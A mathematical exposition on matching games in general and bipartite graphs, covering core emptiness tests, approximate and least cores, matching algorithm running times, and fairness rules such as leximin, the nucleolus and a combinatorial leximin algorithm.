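At c = 130, buyer v1 belongs to the only best matching but gets nothing in the only core allocation. That cannot happen in a two-sided market, where every essential player gets a positive payoff in at least one core allocation. Vazirani (2022), in *New Characterizations of Core Imputations of Matching and b-Matching Games*, explains that his results about who gets paid are weaker in general graphs because the best fractional matchings can include half-weighted edges. Here the half-weighted triangle, which leaves out v1, is also worth 170. Any player who gets a positive payoff in a core allocation is still essential.

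### Testing by doubling the graph

F can be computed with the algorithms for two-sided markets. The trick, which goes back to Nemhauser and Trotter in 1975, is to make two copies of every player:

1. Replace each player i by a seller copy i′ and a buyer copy i″.
2. Replace each edge between i and j by two edges, one from i′ to j″ and one from j′ to i″, each with half the original weight.
3. Find a best matching and an optimal dual in this new graph, which is two-sided because every edge joins a seller copy to a buyer copy.
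4. Translate back. The share of an original edge is 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the matching uses neither, one or both of its copies. The price of player i is the sum of the prices of i′ and i″.

The shares form a fractional matching, since each copy of a player has at most one partner. The prices cover every original edge, because they cover both of its half-weight copies. Translating back preserves the matching's weight and the total of the prices, so these are still equal, and by duality the matching and the prices are both optimal. This also shows that some optimal fractional matching uses only the shares 0, 1/2 and 1, which Balinski proved in 1965.

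For the triangle, the doubled graph is a ring of six edges, each with weight 1/2. Its best matching uses three of them and has weight 3/2, while the triangle's own best matching has weight 1. In a six-player example from Benedek and colleagues, both graphs have a best matching of weight 7, so the core is non-empty. When one player leaves, the best matching falls to 5 in the original graph but only to 5½ in the doubled graph, so the core for the remaining players is empty.

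In 2012, Biró, Kern and Paulusma used this test to decide in O(nm + n² log n) time whether the core is empty. If it is not, their algorithm returns the prices from step 4, which are a core allocation, within the same time. The bound is the same as Fredman and Tarjan's for finding a best matching in a two-sided market.

### Guaranteeing two-thirds

When the core is empty, an outside subsidy can restore stability. The smallest subsidy that does so is F − W, and Biró, Kern and Paulusma's method computes it in the same running time. It is 1/2 for the triangle and 10 for the four-player market with c = 150, where F is 180 and W is 170.

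Without a subsidy, some coalition must receive less than its worth. Vazirani, in *The General Graph Matching Game*, gives an efficient way to pay every coalition at least 2/3 of its worth. The construction starts from the best fractional matching and the prices from the doubled graph. Aziz and Csáji credit the bound itself to earlier work by Faigle and Kern.

The first step is to simplify the half-weighted edges, which form separate paths and cycles. On a path or an even cycle, alternate edges form two matchings of equal weight, since otherwise using only the heavier one would improve the solution. One matching is kept as whole edges and the other is dropped. The fractional matching then consists of whole edges and separate odd cycles of half-weighted edges.

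Now take one of these cycles, with 2k + 1 players whose prices add up to X. Every edge that the fractional matching uses is tight, by complementary slackness. Each player's price therefore counts towards two half-weighted edges, and the cycle makes exactly X. To get a real matching, leave out one player j and pair up the others along the cycle. Their k edges are tight, so together they make X − x(j). Adding this up over all 2k + 1 choices of j gives

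(2k + 1)X − X = 2kX.

The average choice therefore makes 2k/(2k + 1) of X, and the best choice makes at least that much.

Finally, pay each player on such a cycle 2k/(2k + 1) of their price, and pay everybody else their full price. The matching is worth enough to cover these payments. The shortest odd cycle is a triangle, where k = 1, so nobody gets less than 2/3 of their price. The prices at the two ends of each edge add up to at least the edge's weight, so those two players together get at least 2/3 of that weight. By the same argument as for the edge test, every coalition gets at least 2/3 of its worth.

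In general, no fraction larger than 2/3 can be guaranteed. In a triangle, the three players have a total of 1 to divide. Each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to 2, and some pair gets at most 2/3. The guarantee rises to 4/5 if the graph has no odd cycle shorter than 5, and to 10/11 if it has none shorter than 11.

A coalition paid 2/3 of its worth can raise its total by at most half if it leaves. Paying coalitions this much requires moving money from matched players to unmatched ones, which never happens in the core of an assignment game. In the triangle, each player gets 1/3, including the one without a partner. No player there is essential, so nobody could be paid under the two-sided rule of paying only essential players.

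The construction can leave money undistributed. In the four-player market with c = 150, the prices of u1, u2, v1 and v2 are 80, 70, 0 and 30, and all the positive ones lie on the triangle. Paying each player 2/3 of their price uses only 120 of the 170 available. Multiplying every price by W/F, which is 17/18 here, gives about (75.6, 66.1, 0, 28.3), which uses all the money and gives every coalition at least 94% of its worth. No allocation can guarantee a larger fraction here. If the two ends of every edge together got at least a fraction α of its weight, dividing all payoffs by α would produce a cover with total W/α. No cover has a total below F, so α is at most W/F.

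Scaling everybody equally can, however, reduce the payments of players who are in no odd cycle. Aziz and Csáji consider a triangle and a separate pair, with every edge worth 1. W is 2 and F is 5/2, so equal scaling gives each pair 4/5 of its worth. The separate pair gives up 1/5 to support three players it cannot partner with, and it would gain by leaving. Vazirani's payments give that pair its full 1 and each pair in the triangle 2/3. They guarantee a smaller fraction, but only the players in the triangle bear the loss.

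### The least core

Shortfalls can also be measured in money. The *least core* is the set of allocations that make the smallest excess as large as possible. It solves this program:

maximize ε, where x(S) ≥ w(S) + ε for every coalition S,

and the payoffs are not negative and add up to W. In the triangle, the best possible ε is −1/3, because an equal division leaves each pair 1/3 short.

*Computing the Nucleolus of Weighted Cooperative Matching Games in Polynomial Time* (Könemann, Pashkovich and Toth, 2018) includes the grand coalition, whose excess is always zero, in its definition of the least core. With this definition, ε is zero exactly when the core is non-empty, and the least core is then the whole core. Benedek and colleagues leave out the grand and empty coalitions, so their least core can be only part of a non-empty core.

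The edge test is not enough to solve this program, because it shows whether any coalition is short but not how short the worst one is. The shortfalls of separate pairs add up. If the value of two separate unit triangles is divided equally, each pair within a triangle is 1/3 short, so a coalition of one pair from each triangle is 2/3 short.

A matching algorithm can still find the most dissatisfied coalition without listing them all. For an allocation x, each edge's weight w(i,j) is replaced by w(i,j) − x(i) − x(j), the amount by which that pair is short. A maximum-weight matching under the new weights consists of the pairs with the largest combined shortfall. Könemann and colleagues use this to handle the exponentially many conditions.

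A simple version of the method starts with no coalition's condition except the grand coalition's, which keeps ε at or below zero. It solves the program, looks for the most dissatisfied matching, adds the condition for that matching and solves again. It stops when no matching has an excess below the current ε. Here is one possible run for the four-player market with c = 150, starting from the equal split:

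| Round | u1, u2, v1, v2 | Current ε | Most dissatisfied matching | Its excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5, 42.5, 42.5, 42.5 | 0 | u1–u2 | −65 |
| 2 | 75, 75, 10, 10 | 0 | u1–v2 | −25 |
| 3 | 110, 40, 20, 0 | 0 | u2–v2 | −60 |
| 4 | 76.7, 66.7, 0, 26.7 | −6.7 | any pair in the triangle | −6.7 |

The fourth allocation is the only one in the least core. It leaves all three pairs in the triangle short by the same amount of money, about 6.7. Equal scaling leaves them short by the same percentage, so the pair that can make 150 is short by about 8.3 and the pair that can make 100 is short by about 5.6.

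This simple loop could take very many rounds in some cases. The ellipsoid method also finds a violated condition in each round, but it uses that condition to shrink a region that must contain the solution, and it needs only polynomially many rounds. The least core can therefore be computed in polynomial time. Computing the nucleolus starts from the least core and then compares the remaining excesses.

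Vazirani argues that it is fairer to measure a coalition's shortfall as a fraction of its worth than as an amount of money, because the least core may give a coalition with a small worth almost nothing. A graph made of two separate triangles shows that he is right. Suppose each pair in the first triangle can make 1 and each pair in the second can make 100, so the total is 101. A coalition of one pair from each triangle can also make 101. The nine such coalitions receive two-thirds of 101 on average, so at least one is always short by at least 33.67. If the second triangle gets the whole 101 in equal shares, no coalition is short by more than that. The least core therefore includes an allocation that pays the first triangle nothing, while a 2/3-approximate core allocation must give each pair in that triangle at least 2/3.

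Money can still be the better measure if leaving has a fixed cost, such as legal fees, because a coalition would then leave only when its shortfall exceeds that cost. For matching games, Vazirani's own theorem implies a bound on the shortfalls in the least core, although he also objects that nobody has bounded them. The theorem shows that every coalition can get at least 2/3 of its worth, so none needs to be short by more than W/3. The least core does at least as well, and its largest shortfall on the unit triangle is W/3.

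### How fast is matching in general graphs?

W is harder to compute when the graph has odd cycles. The Hungarian method's search depends on knowing which side each player is on, but around an odd cycle it can reach the same player as a member of either side, depending on the direction it takes. In 1965 Jack Edmonds solved this by shrinking the cycle, which he called a *blossom*, to a single point. The search continues in the smaller graph, and the algorithm expands the blossom again once it has found a path.

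When edges have weights, Edmonds's method puts prices on blossoms as well as on players. In the unit triangle, it can end with a price of 1 on the blossom and 0 on each player. Vazirani points out that there is no natural way to divide a blossom's price among its players that would restore the core. So the prices that prove a matching optimal in a general graph do not always form an allocation, which is why the emptiness test takes its prices from the doubled graph.

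Edmonds's first algorithm, for graphs without weights, took O(n⁴) steps. According to *Solving large-scale maximum weight non-bipartite matching in Euclidean space* (2026), later versions for weighted graphs reduced this to O(n³). Gabow then reached O(n(m + n log n)) with a data structure for handling blossoms faster. This equals Fredman and Tarjan's bound for two-sided graphs, so for arbitrary real weights, odd cycles add at most a constant factor to the best of these bounds. For whole-number weights up to N, the scaling algorithm of Duan, Pettie and Su takes O(m√n log(nN)) steps.

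Very small whole-number weights allow a different approach based on matrix multiplication. *Algebraic Algorithms for b-matching, Shortest Undirected Paths, and f-factors* cites a bound of roughly N · n^ω, where N is the largest weight and n^ω is the time to multiply two n × n matrices. *OpenAI Math Collection*, an index of results that OpenAI released in October 2026, lists a proof that ω is at most 9/4. The matrix-multiplication bound beats the scaling bound on dense graphs with weights of 1 or 2, but the factor N makes the approach too slow for weights in the millions.

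The largest recent gains are for graphs without weights, where the aim is to form as many pairs as possible. Micali and Vazirani published an O(m√n) algorithm for this in 1980. The algorithm is fairly simple, but proving it correct is very hard. Izumi (2025) recounts that Vazirani made several attempts at a complete proof over more than forty years. In October 2026, two faster algorithms appeared within a day of each other. *Maximum Cardinality Matching in n^(2+o(1)) Time* (Li, Li and Zhang, 2026) improved the bound for dense graphs, and OpenAI released an algorithm that takes m^(1+o(1)) steps on any graph.

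Li and colleagues use essentially the same doubled graph as the emptiness test and treat matching as a flow through it. They also require that whenever the flow uses the edge from i′ to j″, it uses the mirror-image edge from j′ to i″. This ensures that the flow corresponds to a real matching rather than to half-weighted odd cycles. The algorithm improves the flow one path at a time. It finds each path by sampling edges instead of reading the whole graph, so a path takes n^(1+o(1)) steps on average.

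OpenAI's result does not appear to cover weighted graphs. The collection lists it as "Almost-linear-time exact matching and prescribed-degree factors in general graphs", and Li and colleagues say it solves the same unweighted problem as theirs. *An Experimental Evaluation of Maximum Weighted Matching Algorithms* (2026), which appeared the following month, still names the algorithms of Gabow and of Duan, Pettie and Su as the fastest for weighted graphs.

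The table applies the main bounds to 10,000 players, first with 50,000 edges and then with 50 million, about the number of edges when every pair can form a partnership. As before, the largest weight is 1,000,000 and the step counts omit constant factors.

| Algorithm | Running time | Weights | Steps, sparse | Steps, dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds, later versions | n³ | any | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
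| Gabow | n(m + n log n) | any | 1.8 billion | 500 billion |
| Duan, Pettie and Su | m√n log(nN) | whole numbers | 170 million | 170 billion |
| Micali and Vazirani | m√n | none | 5 million | 5 billion |
| Li and colleagues | n^(2+o(1)) | none | 100 million × unknown factor | 100 million × unknown factor |
| OpenAI | m^(1+o(1)) | none | 50,000 × unknown factor | 50 million × unknown factor |

The unweighted result still speeds up the emptiness test for weighted games. Given the optimal prices from the doubled graph, the core is non-empty exactly when some matching uses only tight edges and includes every player with a positive price. Once the tight edges are known, checking whether such a matching exists no longer involves weights. To check, we can make two copies of the graph of tight edges and add an edge between the two copies of each player whose price is zero. The combined graph has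 a perfect matching exactly when the matching we want exists.

If the weights are whole numbers no larger than some power of n, the two-sided algorithm of Chen and colleagues and a shortest-path computation give the prices, and OpenAI's algorithm then resolves the remaining question. Each of these two stages takes m^(1+o(1)) steps. For such weights, it therefore takes almost linear time to decide whether the core is empty and to find a core allocation if it is not. The fastest known algorithms for finding a best matching directly in a weighted general graph are slower.

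## Which core allocations count as fair?

A fast algorithm finds a core allocation, but not necessarily a fair one. The Hungarian method, for example, always returns the corner of the core that is best for one side. Other rules select an allocation using a fairness criterion. Some even out the payoffs of individual players, while the nucleolus evens out the excesses of coalitions.

### Who can get anything?

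No rule can help a player who gets nothing in every core allocation, so we first need to identify these players. Besides essential players, who are in every best matching, Vazirani distinguishes *viable* players, who are in some but not all, and *subpar* players, who are in none. Edges are classified the same way. The four-player market has only one best matching, so all four players and the edges u1–v1 and u2–v2 are essential. The edge u1–v2 is subpar. In the shoe market, the owners of left shoes are essential, the owners of right shoes are viable, and every edge is viable.

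In an assignment game, a player gets a positive payoff in some core allocation exactly when the player is essential. Complementary slackness has already ruled out everybody else. To show that each essential player does get something, Vazirani uses a theorem about linear programs called strict complementarity. A more elementary proof adds one player to the market:

1. Let i be an essential player, and let d be the amount by which the total W falls if i leaves. Every best matching includes i, so d is positive.
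2. Add a player z on the opposite side who can trade only with i, for a gain of d. A matching that pairs i with z is worth at most (W − d) + d = W. The best total is therefore still W, and the old best matching still achieves it.
3. The new market is also an assignment game, so it has a core allocation. The old best matching leaves z out, so z gets nothing. The edge between i and z then requires that i get at least d.
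4. Remove z. The remaining payoffs still cover every edge and add up to W, so they are a core allocation of the original market, and i gets at least d.

Since d is also the most that i can get in the core, the proof confirms that every player reaches this limit in some core allocation. *On Assignment Games*, a survey by Raghavan and Sudhölter (2006), includes this property.

Step 3 can fail in a general graph because adding the extra player may leave the core empty. In the earlier example where the two sellers could make 130 together, v1 is essential but never gets anything. If we add a partner with whom v1 could make 40, the best matching is still worth 170, but fractional trades reach 210, so the core is empty.

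The core conditions are linear, so the average of any core allocations is also in the core. Each essential player gets a positive payoff in some core allocation, and averaging one such allocation per essential player gives a core allocation in which they all get a positive payoff. The fairness rules for individuals apply only to essential players. The other players get zero in every core allocation, so including them would always make the lowest payoff and the product of the payoffs zero.

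### Six rules

In the first four rules below, "payoffs" means the payoffs of essential players.

- *Leximin.* List each core allocation's payoffs from lowest to highest, and compare two lists at the first place where they differ. The larger entry wins. The winner among all core allocations has the highest possible lowest payoff, then the highest possible second-lowest payoff, and so on.
- *Leximax.* List the payoffs from highest to lowest. At the first difference, the smaller entry wins.
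- *Min-spread.* Choose a core allocation with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoffs.
- *Nash.* Choose the core allocation with the largest product of payoffs.
- *Nucleolus.* Make the same comparison as in leximin, but with the excesses of all coalitions except the empty one and the grand coalition. The result is in the core whenever the core is non-empty.
- *Midpoint.* Take the average of the sellers' corner and the buyers' corner.

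David Schmeidler defined the nucleolus in 1969, and Gerald Thompson proposed the midpoint as a "fair division point" in 1981. The product rule comes from John Nash's theory of bargaining, which Compte and Jehiel extended to the core in *The Coalitional Nash Bargaining Solution* (2010). *Egalitarian solutions in the core* introduced the leximin rule for the cores of games in general, applying the philosopher John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. *LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* (2023) called the min-spread rule "equitable", but Vazirani later used that name for leximin and leximax instead. The November 2025 revision of his paper *Fair Core Imputations for the Assignment Game* treats min-spread, leximin and leximax as fairness rules for individuals.

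### What the rules do in the four-player market

Vazirani used this market to show that the rules differ:

| Rule | u1 | u2 | v1 | v2 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Midpoint | 40 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Nash (rounded) | 43.5 | 33.5 | 26.5 | 66.5 | 40 |
| Leximax | 55 | 45 | 15 | 55 | 40 |
| Nucleolus | 50 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 60 |

Under leximin, the houses sell for $240,000 and $330,000. Under the nucleolus, they sell for $250,000 and $320,000.

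We can check most of these rows by hand. As before, let a and b be the payoffs of u1 and u2, with a − b at least 10. Together, players u2 and v1 get b + (70 − a), which is at most 60, so at least one of them gets 30 or less. The leximin allocation gives them 30 each. Players u1 and v2 together get at least 110, so at least one of them gets 55 or more. The leximax allocation gives them 55 each.

Both allocations lie on the edge of the triangle where a − b = 10. If x is the payoff of v1, the allocations on this edge are

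(70 − x, 60 − x, x, 40 + x), with x between 0 and 60.

The Nash allocation is also on this edge, at the x that maximizes the product of these four numbers. This x is irrational, about 26.479.

No core allocation has a spread below 40, because v2 always gets at least 40 more than v1:

(100 − b) − (70 − a) = 30 + (a − b) ≥ 40.

The spread equals 40 only on the part of the edge where v1 has the lowest payoff and v2 the highest, which is where x is between 15 and 30. The min-spread rule therefore accepts every allocation from leximax to leximin, including the Nash allocation. This result depends on counting all essential players, even those who get nothing. The abstract of Vazirani's revised paper describes the spread as the gap between the largest and smallest *positive* payoffs. Taken literally, that definition would select (70, 50, 0, 50), where v1 gets nothing and is ignored, leaving a gap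 of only 20.

The coalitions that determine the nucleolus are u2 alone, v1 alone and the pair u1–v2. Their excesses are b, 70 − a and a − b − 10, which always add up to 60, so the smallest is at most 20. It equals 20 only at (50, 20, 20, 80), where every other coalition has an excess of at least 20, except the two trading pairs, whose excess is always zero.

The midpoint equals the leximin allocation here by coincidence. From one corner to the other, u2's payoff falls from 60 to 0 while v1's rises from 0 to 60, so their payoffs are equal at the midpoint. These two players happen to be the poorest.

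### Why leximin gives a single answer

Every game with a non-empty core has exactly one leximin core allocation. Vazirani proves this by averaging, and this is a slightly shorter version of the argument. Suppose p and q are two different leximin core allocations, and let r be their average, which is also in the core.

1. Look at the players whose payoffs differ between p and q. Let s be the lowest payoff that any of them gets in either allocation, and suppose that someone gets it in p. (Otherwise, swap the names p and q.)
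2. In r, all of these players get more than s, because each one's two payoffs are at least s and are not equal.
3. Every other player gets the same in r as in p.
4. The payoffs of s or less in r are therefore the same as in p, except that at least one payoff of s is missing. At the first place where the two sorted lists differ, p has s and r has something larger. So r beats p, which contradicts the assumption that p is a leximin allocation.

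The same argument works for leximax if we start from the highest payoff instead. It also works for the nucleolus with excesses in place of payoffs, since a coalition's excess in r is the average of its excesses in p and q. The Nash allocation is unique too, because the average of two different allocations with the same positive product has a larger product. But the average of two min-spread allocations has the same spread as they do, so a whole line segment of allocations can satisfy that rule.

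### Is one allocation simply the most equal?

Economists often use the *Lorenz criterion* to compare inequality. One allocation Lorenz dominates another if its poorest player gets at least as much, its two poorest players together get at least as much, and so on, and at least one of these totals is strictly larger. If one core allocation dominated all the others, people who wanted equality would largely agree on it.

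Dutta and Ray (1989) found in *A Concept of Egalitarianism Under Participation Constraints* that the "egalitarian solution" of a *convex* game is in the core and Lorenz dominates every other core allocation, so leximin and leximax both select it. A game is convex if a player adds at least as much to a large coalition as to a smaller one inside it.

Assignment markets are rarely convex. For example, v1 and u1 can make 70 together, but adding v1 to a group of u1 and v2 doesn't change the group's worth, because u1 has only one house and can make more by selling it to v2. Raghavan and Sudhölter report that an assignment game is convex only if no player could make money with anyone except their own partner, which rules out markets with competing offers.

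In the four-player market, adding up the payoffs from the poorest player upwards gives these totals:

| Rule | Poorest | Two poorest | Three poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Nash (rounded) | 26.5 | 60 | 103.5 |
| Leximax | 15 | 60 | 115 |
| Nucleolus | 20 | 40 | 90 |

Only the leximin allocation gives the poorest player 30, but leximax gives the three poorest a larger total together, so no core allocation dominates all the others. The undominated allocations are exactly the segment where v1 gets between 15 and 30. *On the set of Lorenz-maximal imputations in the core of a balanced game* (2001) proposes this kind of set as a solution, but someone would still have to choose an allocation from it. The nucleolus is outside the set because leximin gives a larger total in every column.

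Dutta and Ray's solution can also fail to exist outside convex games. They allow a coalition to object to an allocation only if it would divide its own money by the same egalitarian rule. In one of their examples, which we can read as a market, a seller can make 1 with either of two buyers. The seller and one buyer on their own would each take 1/2, so if the seller gets 1/2 or less, he and a buyer who gets less than 1/2 would object. Any amount above 1/2 prevents this objection, and smaller amounts are more equal, but there is no smallest number above 1/2, so no allocation is the most equal. The core of this market does exist, and its only allocation gives the seller everything.

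### The case for leximin and leximax

Vazirani wants a rule to make individual payoffs as equal as the core allows without favouring either side, and wants a combinatorial algorithm to be able to compute the result in polynomial, preferably strongly polynomial, time. He calls leximin and leximax "clear winners" over the Nash allocation and the nucleolus.

Vazirani objects that the nucleolus doesn't meet the first requirement, as its spread of 60 shows. Starting from (50, 20, 20, 80), v2 could give u2 another 20, and the resulting allocation, (50, 40, 20, 60), would still be in the core. A rule meant to equalize payoffs should make that transfer. Vazirani attributes the larger spread to the nucleolus considering exponentially many coalitions and giving individuals no special weight. But Llerena, Núñez and Rafels point out in *An axiomatization of the nucleolus of assignment markets* that only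 single players and buyer–seller pairs affect the nucleolus in an assignment game. Here, the whole difference between leximin and the nucleolus comes from the pair u1–v2, whose excess is zero under leximin and 20 under the nucleolus.

The second requirement counts against the Nash allocation, whose payoffs can be irrational even when every weight is a whole number. No algorithm that only adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides can produce such payoffs exactly. This objection is weak in practice, since payments are rounded to the nearest cent anyway. The nucleolus meets the requirement in assignment games, because Solymosi and Raghavan published a strongly polynomial algorithm for it in 1994. Vazirani's argument that the nucleolus is hard to compute applies to other games.

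Leximin is the natural choice if the aim is to protect the weakest player, and leximax if the aim is to prevent windfalls. *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and $b$-Matching Games* (2024) explains that leximin makes poor players richer, while leximax makes rich players less rich and so helps the poor indirectly. But that help may go to the wrong player. In the four-player market, v1 and v2 each get 15 less under leximax than under leximin, even though v1 gets only 30 under leximin.

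The allocation the min-spread rule picks for a market can depend on people outside that market. Suppose another seller and buyer join the four players but can trade only with each other.

- If they can make 20, the lowest payoff in the whole game is at most 10 and the highest is at least 55. The smallest possible spread is 45, and reaching it requires the leximax allocation for the original four.
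- If they can make 200, the highest payoff is at least 100 and the lowest is at most 30. The smallest possible spread is 70, and reaching it requires the leximin allocation for the original four.

A pair that never deals with v1 therefore determines whether v1 gets 15 or 30. Under both leximin and leximax, however, the original four players get the same payoffs as before, and the new pair splits its money evenly.

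### Should an unused offer count?

A market with two edges shows what supporters of the nucleolus care about. A trade between seller u1 and buyer v1 is worth 100, and a trade between u1 and buyer v2 is worth 60. In the core, u1 trades with v1, and v2 gets nothing. Since v2 would give u1 all 60, u1 gets between 60 and 100, and v1 gets the rest.

| Rule | u1 | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leximin, leximax, min-spread and Nash | 60 | 40 | 0 |
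| Nucleolus and midpoint | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Under leximin, u1 gets only the 60 that v2 would have paid him, and v1 gets the remaining 40. Under the nucleolus, u1 and v1 split that 40 evenly, so u1 gets 80 and v1 gets 20.

The difference is clearer if the second edge can have any weight c up to 100. Leximin gives u1 the larger of 50 and c, while the nucleolus gives him (100 + c)/2. When c = 40, leximin still divides the 100 evenly, but the nucleolus gives u1 70. A supporter of leximin could say that u1 would never accept 40 from v2 when an even split with v1 gives him 50. A supporter of the nucleolus could reply that without v1, u1 could still get up to 40 with v2, while v1 would get nothing without u1.

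Bargaining theory does not settle which core allocation is fair. *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) gives axioms for a version of the Nash product in which coalitions' threats limit the possible divisions but are not subtracted from payoffs. The core conditions work the same way under the Nash rule here, which gives 60 and 40. The nucleolus instead treats the offer from v2 as a starting point.

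In the four-player market, leximin gives u1 the 40 he could get by selling to v2 instead (110 − 70 = 40). The other 30 from his trade goes to v1, who has no alternative. Likewise, v2 gets only what u1 could offer, and u2 keeps the other 30. The nucleolus instead splits evenly whatever each pair makes beyond such alternatives, so it is one of the balanced outcomes that players can reach by bargaining.

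Llerena and colleagues give an axiomatic argument for the nucleolus. They allow each player to have a *reservation value*, which is what the player gets without a partner, and they prove that the nucleolus is the only rule satisfying two conditions:

- *Consistency.* Suppose that some players leave with the payoffs the rule gave them. The remaining players can still trade with them, as long as those who left get the same payoffs as before. If such a trade would bring a remaining player more than their reservation value, it becomes their new reservation value. Applying the rule to the smaller market must then give everyone who remains the same payoff as before.
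- *Symmetry between the sides.* If there are as many buyers as sellers, the seller who gains least over his reservation value must gain as much as the buyer who gains least over theirs.

In the two-edge market, these conditions determine the allocation. Suppose v2 leaves with nothing. Because u1 could still make 60 with v2, his reservation value is now 60, and v1's is 0. One seller and one buyer remain, so symmetry requires them to split the 40 above their reservation values equally. So u1 gets 80 and v1 gets 20.

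The midpoint satisfies the symmetry condition but not consistency. If u2 and v2 leave the four-player market with their midpoint payoffs of 30 and 70, u1's reservation value becomes 40. He can then get between 40 and 70, so the midpoint rule gives him 55 instead of 40. If they leave with their nucleolus payoffs instead, v2 takes 80 and u1's reservation value is 30. He can then get between 30 and 70, and the middle of that range is 50, the same as his original nucleolus payoff.

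The theorem will not persuade someone who wants equal payoffs, because its symmetry condition measures gains relative to reservation values. In the two-edge market, this condition assumes that u1 deserves credit for the offer from v2. Llerena and colleagues show that the nucleolus follows from this assumption and consistency, but accepting the assumption is an ethical choice.

Regardless of this choice, the nucleolus has the advantage of existing even when the core is empty. In the unit triangle, it gives each player 1/3. In the four-player market where the sellers could make 150 together, it is the only allocation in the least core. Both games have empty cores, so neither has a leximin core allocation. We could apply the leximin comparison to the least core, but we would then be considering the excesses of coalitions before the payoffs of individuals.

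## How are the leximin, leximax and min-spread allocations computed?

Because the core conditions are linear, a linear program can find a core allocation with the best possible lowest payoff. It needs one extra variable, t:

maximize t, where x is a core allocation and x(i) ≥ t for every essential player i.

*LP-Duality Theory and the Cores of Games* gives this program and two similar ones. The first minimizes h subject to x(i) ≤ h, which makes the highest payoff as low as possible. The second minimizes h − t under both sets of conditions, so a single linear program finds a min-spread allocation.

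Leximin usually takes several linear programs, because the first determines only the lowest payoff. In the earlier market with an extra seller and buyer, who can trade only with each other and together make 20, the best t is 10. The first program then allows any core allocation that pays the original four at least 10 each, including (60, 10, 10, 90), although leximin gives them (40, 30, 30, 70).

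The remedy is to work in rounds:

1. Solve the program for the best t.
2. Find the players who are *stuck*, meaning that they get exactly t in every solution that achieves the best t.
3. Fix the stuck players' payoffs at t, remove their conditions x(i) ≥ t, and solve the program again for the others.

Every round finds at least one stuck player. If each player got more than t in some best solution, the average of those solutions would give everyone more than t, so t would not be the best. So there are at most n rounds.

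The dual of the program identifies a stuck player. It has a multiplier for each condition x(i) ≥ t, and the multipliers add up to 1, so at least one is positive. By complementary slackness, a player with a positive multiplier is stuck. Vazirani also cites a 1985 method by Freund, Roundy and Todd that finds all the stuck players with a single linear program. The rounds for leximax are the same, except that they lower the highest payoff and fix the players stuck at the top.

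These rounds run in strongly polynomial time with Tardos's 1986 method. Its number of steps depends on the coefficients on the left-hand sides of the inequalities, which are all 0, 1 or −1 here. The edge weights and fixed payoffs appear only on the right-hand sides, so the number of digits in them doesn't affect the number of steps. The fixed payoffs also don't get longer from round to round. If the weights are whole numbers, every leximin payoff is a whole number or half of one, which follows from the combinatorial algorithm below. A strongly polynomial method for leximin and leximax has therefore been possible since 1986.

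### A strongly polynomial algorithm for every linear program

OpenAI's algorithm of November 2026 removes the restriction on the coefficients. It does not improve on the guarantee of Tardos's method for the three rules in an assignment game, but it would matter for a rule that compares payoffs with claims. For example, a rule might maximize the lowest return x(i)/c(i), where c(i) is the amount player i has invested. The conditions then become x(i) ≥ c(i) · t, so the investments are coefficients and their bit length increases Tardos's bound but not the new one.

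On the same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai, who led an online collaboration on the question in 2010, describes the conjecture as a polynomial limit on the number of edges needed to travel between any two corners of a polytope. Since it is false, a simplex method that only walks from corner to corner cannot be polynomial for every linear program. Huiberts expects little practical effect. She reports that the smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10^(10^19). Real solvers also perturb the limits in the program slightly, and she and her coauthors had already proved that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time.

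Combinatorial algorithms still offer speed and insight. A linear-programming solver has to read all m edge conditions in each round, so n rounds take at least mn steps. Vazirani's combinatorial algorithm takes O(mn log n) steps after a preparatory stage, which is only a logarithmic factor more. It is also exact. If a solver with rounded arithmetic returns 29.9999 instead of 30, it is unclear which players are stuck, and a mistake about this affects all the later rounds. Each time the combinatorial algorithm stops, it also shows which other players keep someone's payoff from rising.

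### Components that move together

Most combinatorial methods of this type start with prices that break some condition and repair them until every condition holds. The Hungarian method, for instance, starts with prices whose total is too high. Vazirani starts with a best matching and any core allocation. These already satisfy all the conditions of both linear programs, so he needed a different measure of progress. He also could not look only at the corners of the core, because the leximin allocation can lie between them. In the four-player market, it is halfway along one side of the triangle.

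The algorithm first finds which payoffs have to change together. An edge that belongs to at least one best matching is tight in every core allocation, meaning that its two players' payoffs add up to exactly the edge's weight. These edges connect the players into *components*. If a seller in a component gains 5, each buyer tied to that seller by such an edge must lose 5, the other sellers tied to those buyers must gain 5, and so on through the component. A single number therefore determines all the payoffs in a component.

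Some components cannot move at all. A player who is left out of some best matching gets nothing in every core allocation, and that zero determines all the other payoffs in the component. The shoe market is one large component of this kind. Vazirani proves that a component can move exactly when all its players are essential. If the best matching is unique, each matched pair is a component that can move. If instead every seller can make 1 with every buyer and there are as many sellers as buyers, the whole market is one component that can move, where each seller gets the same amount a and each buyer gets 1 − a.

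*Shifting* a component towards the buyers means raising every buyer's payoff in it and lowering every seller's by the same amount. The endpoints of each edge inside the component keep the same total payoff, so only edges to other components can end up with a total below their weight.

### Raising the clock

The leximin algorithm uses a number called the clock, which starts at the lowest payoff of any essential player and rises steadily. At any moment each component is waiting, active or stopped. The steps are these:

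1. **Start.** Find a best matching and a core allocation, and divide the players into components. Components that cannot move count as stopped, and all the others wait.
2. **Activation.** When the clock reaches the lowest payoff in a waiting component, the component becomes active. It shifts towards the side with its poorest player, at the same speed as the clock, so its lowest payoff keeps up with the clock.
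3. **Balance.** If a player on the losing side of an active component falls to the level of the clock, the component has a poorest player on both sides. A shift in either direction would now hurt one of them, so the component stops.
4. **Merger.** Sometimes a tight edge leads from a losing player to a player in a waiting component, and any further loss would take the edge below its weight. The waiting component then joins the active one and shifts in the same direction, so the player at the far end gains what the losing player gives up.
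5. **Collision.** If such an edge leads to a stopped component, the active component stops too. If it leads to an active component shifting the other way, the players at both ends are losing, and both components stop.
6. **Release.** When a merged component stops, only the parts responsible for the stop remain stopped. The others go back to waiting.

The algorithm ends when every component has stopped. A computer can calculate when the next event will happen and move the clock straight to that moment. The clock never passes half the weight of the heaviest edge, since the poorer player in a matched pair can have at most half of what the pair makes.

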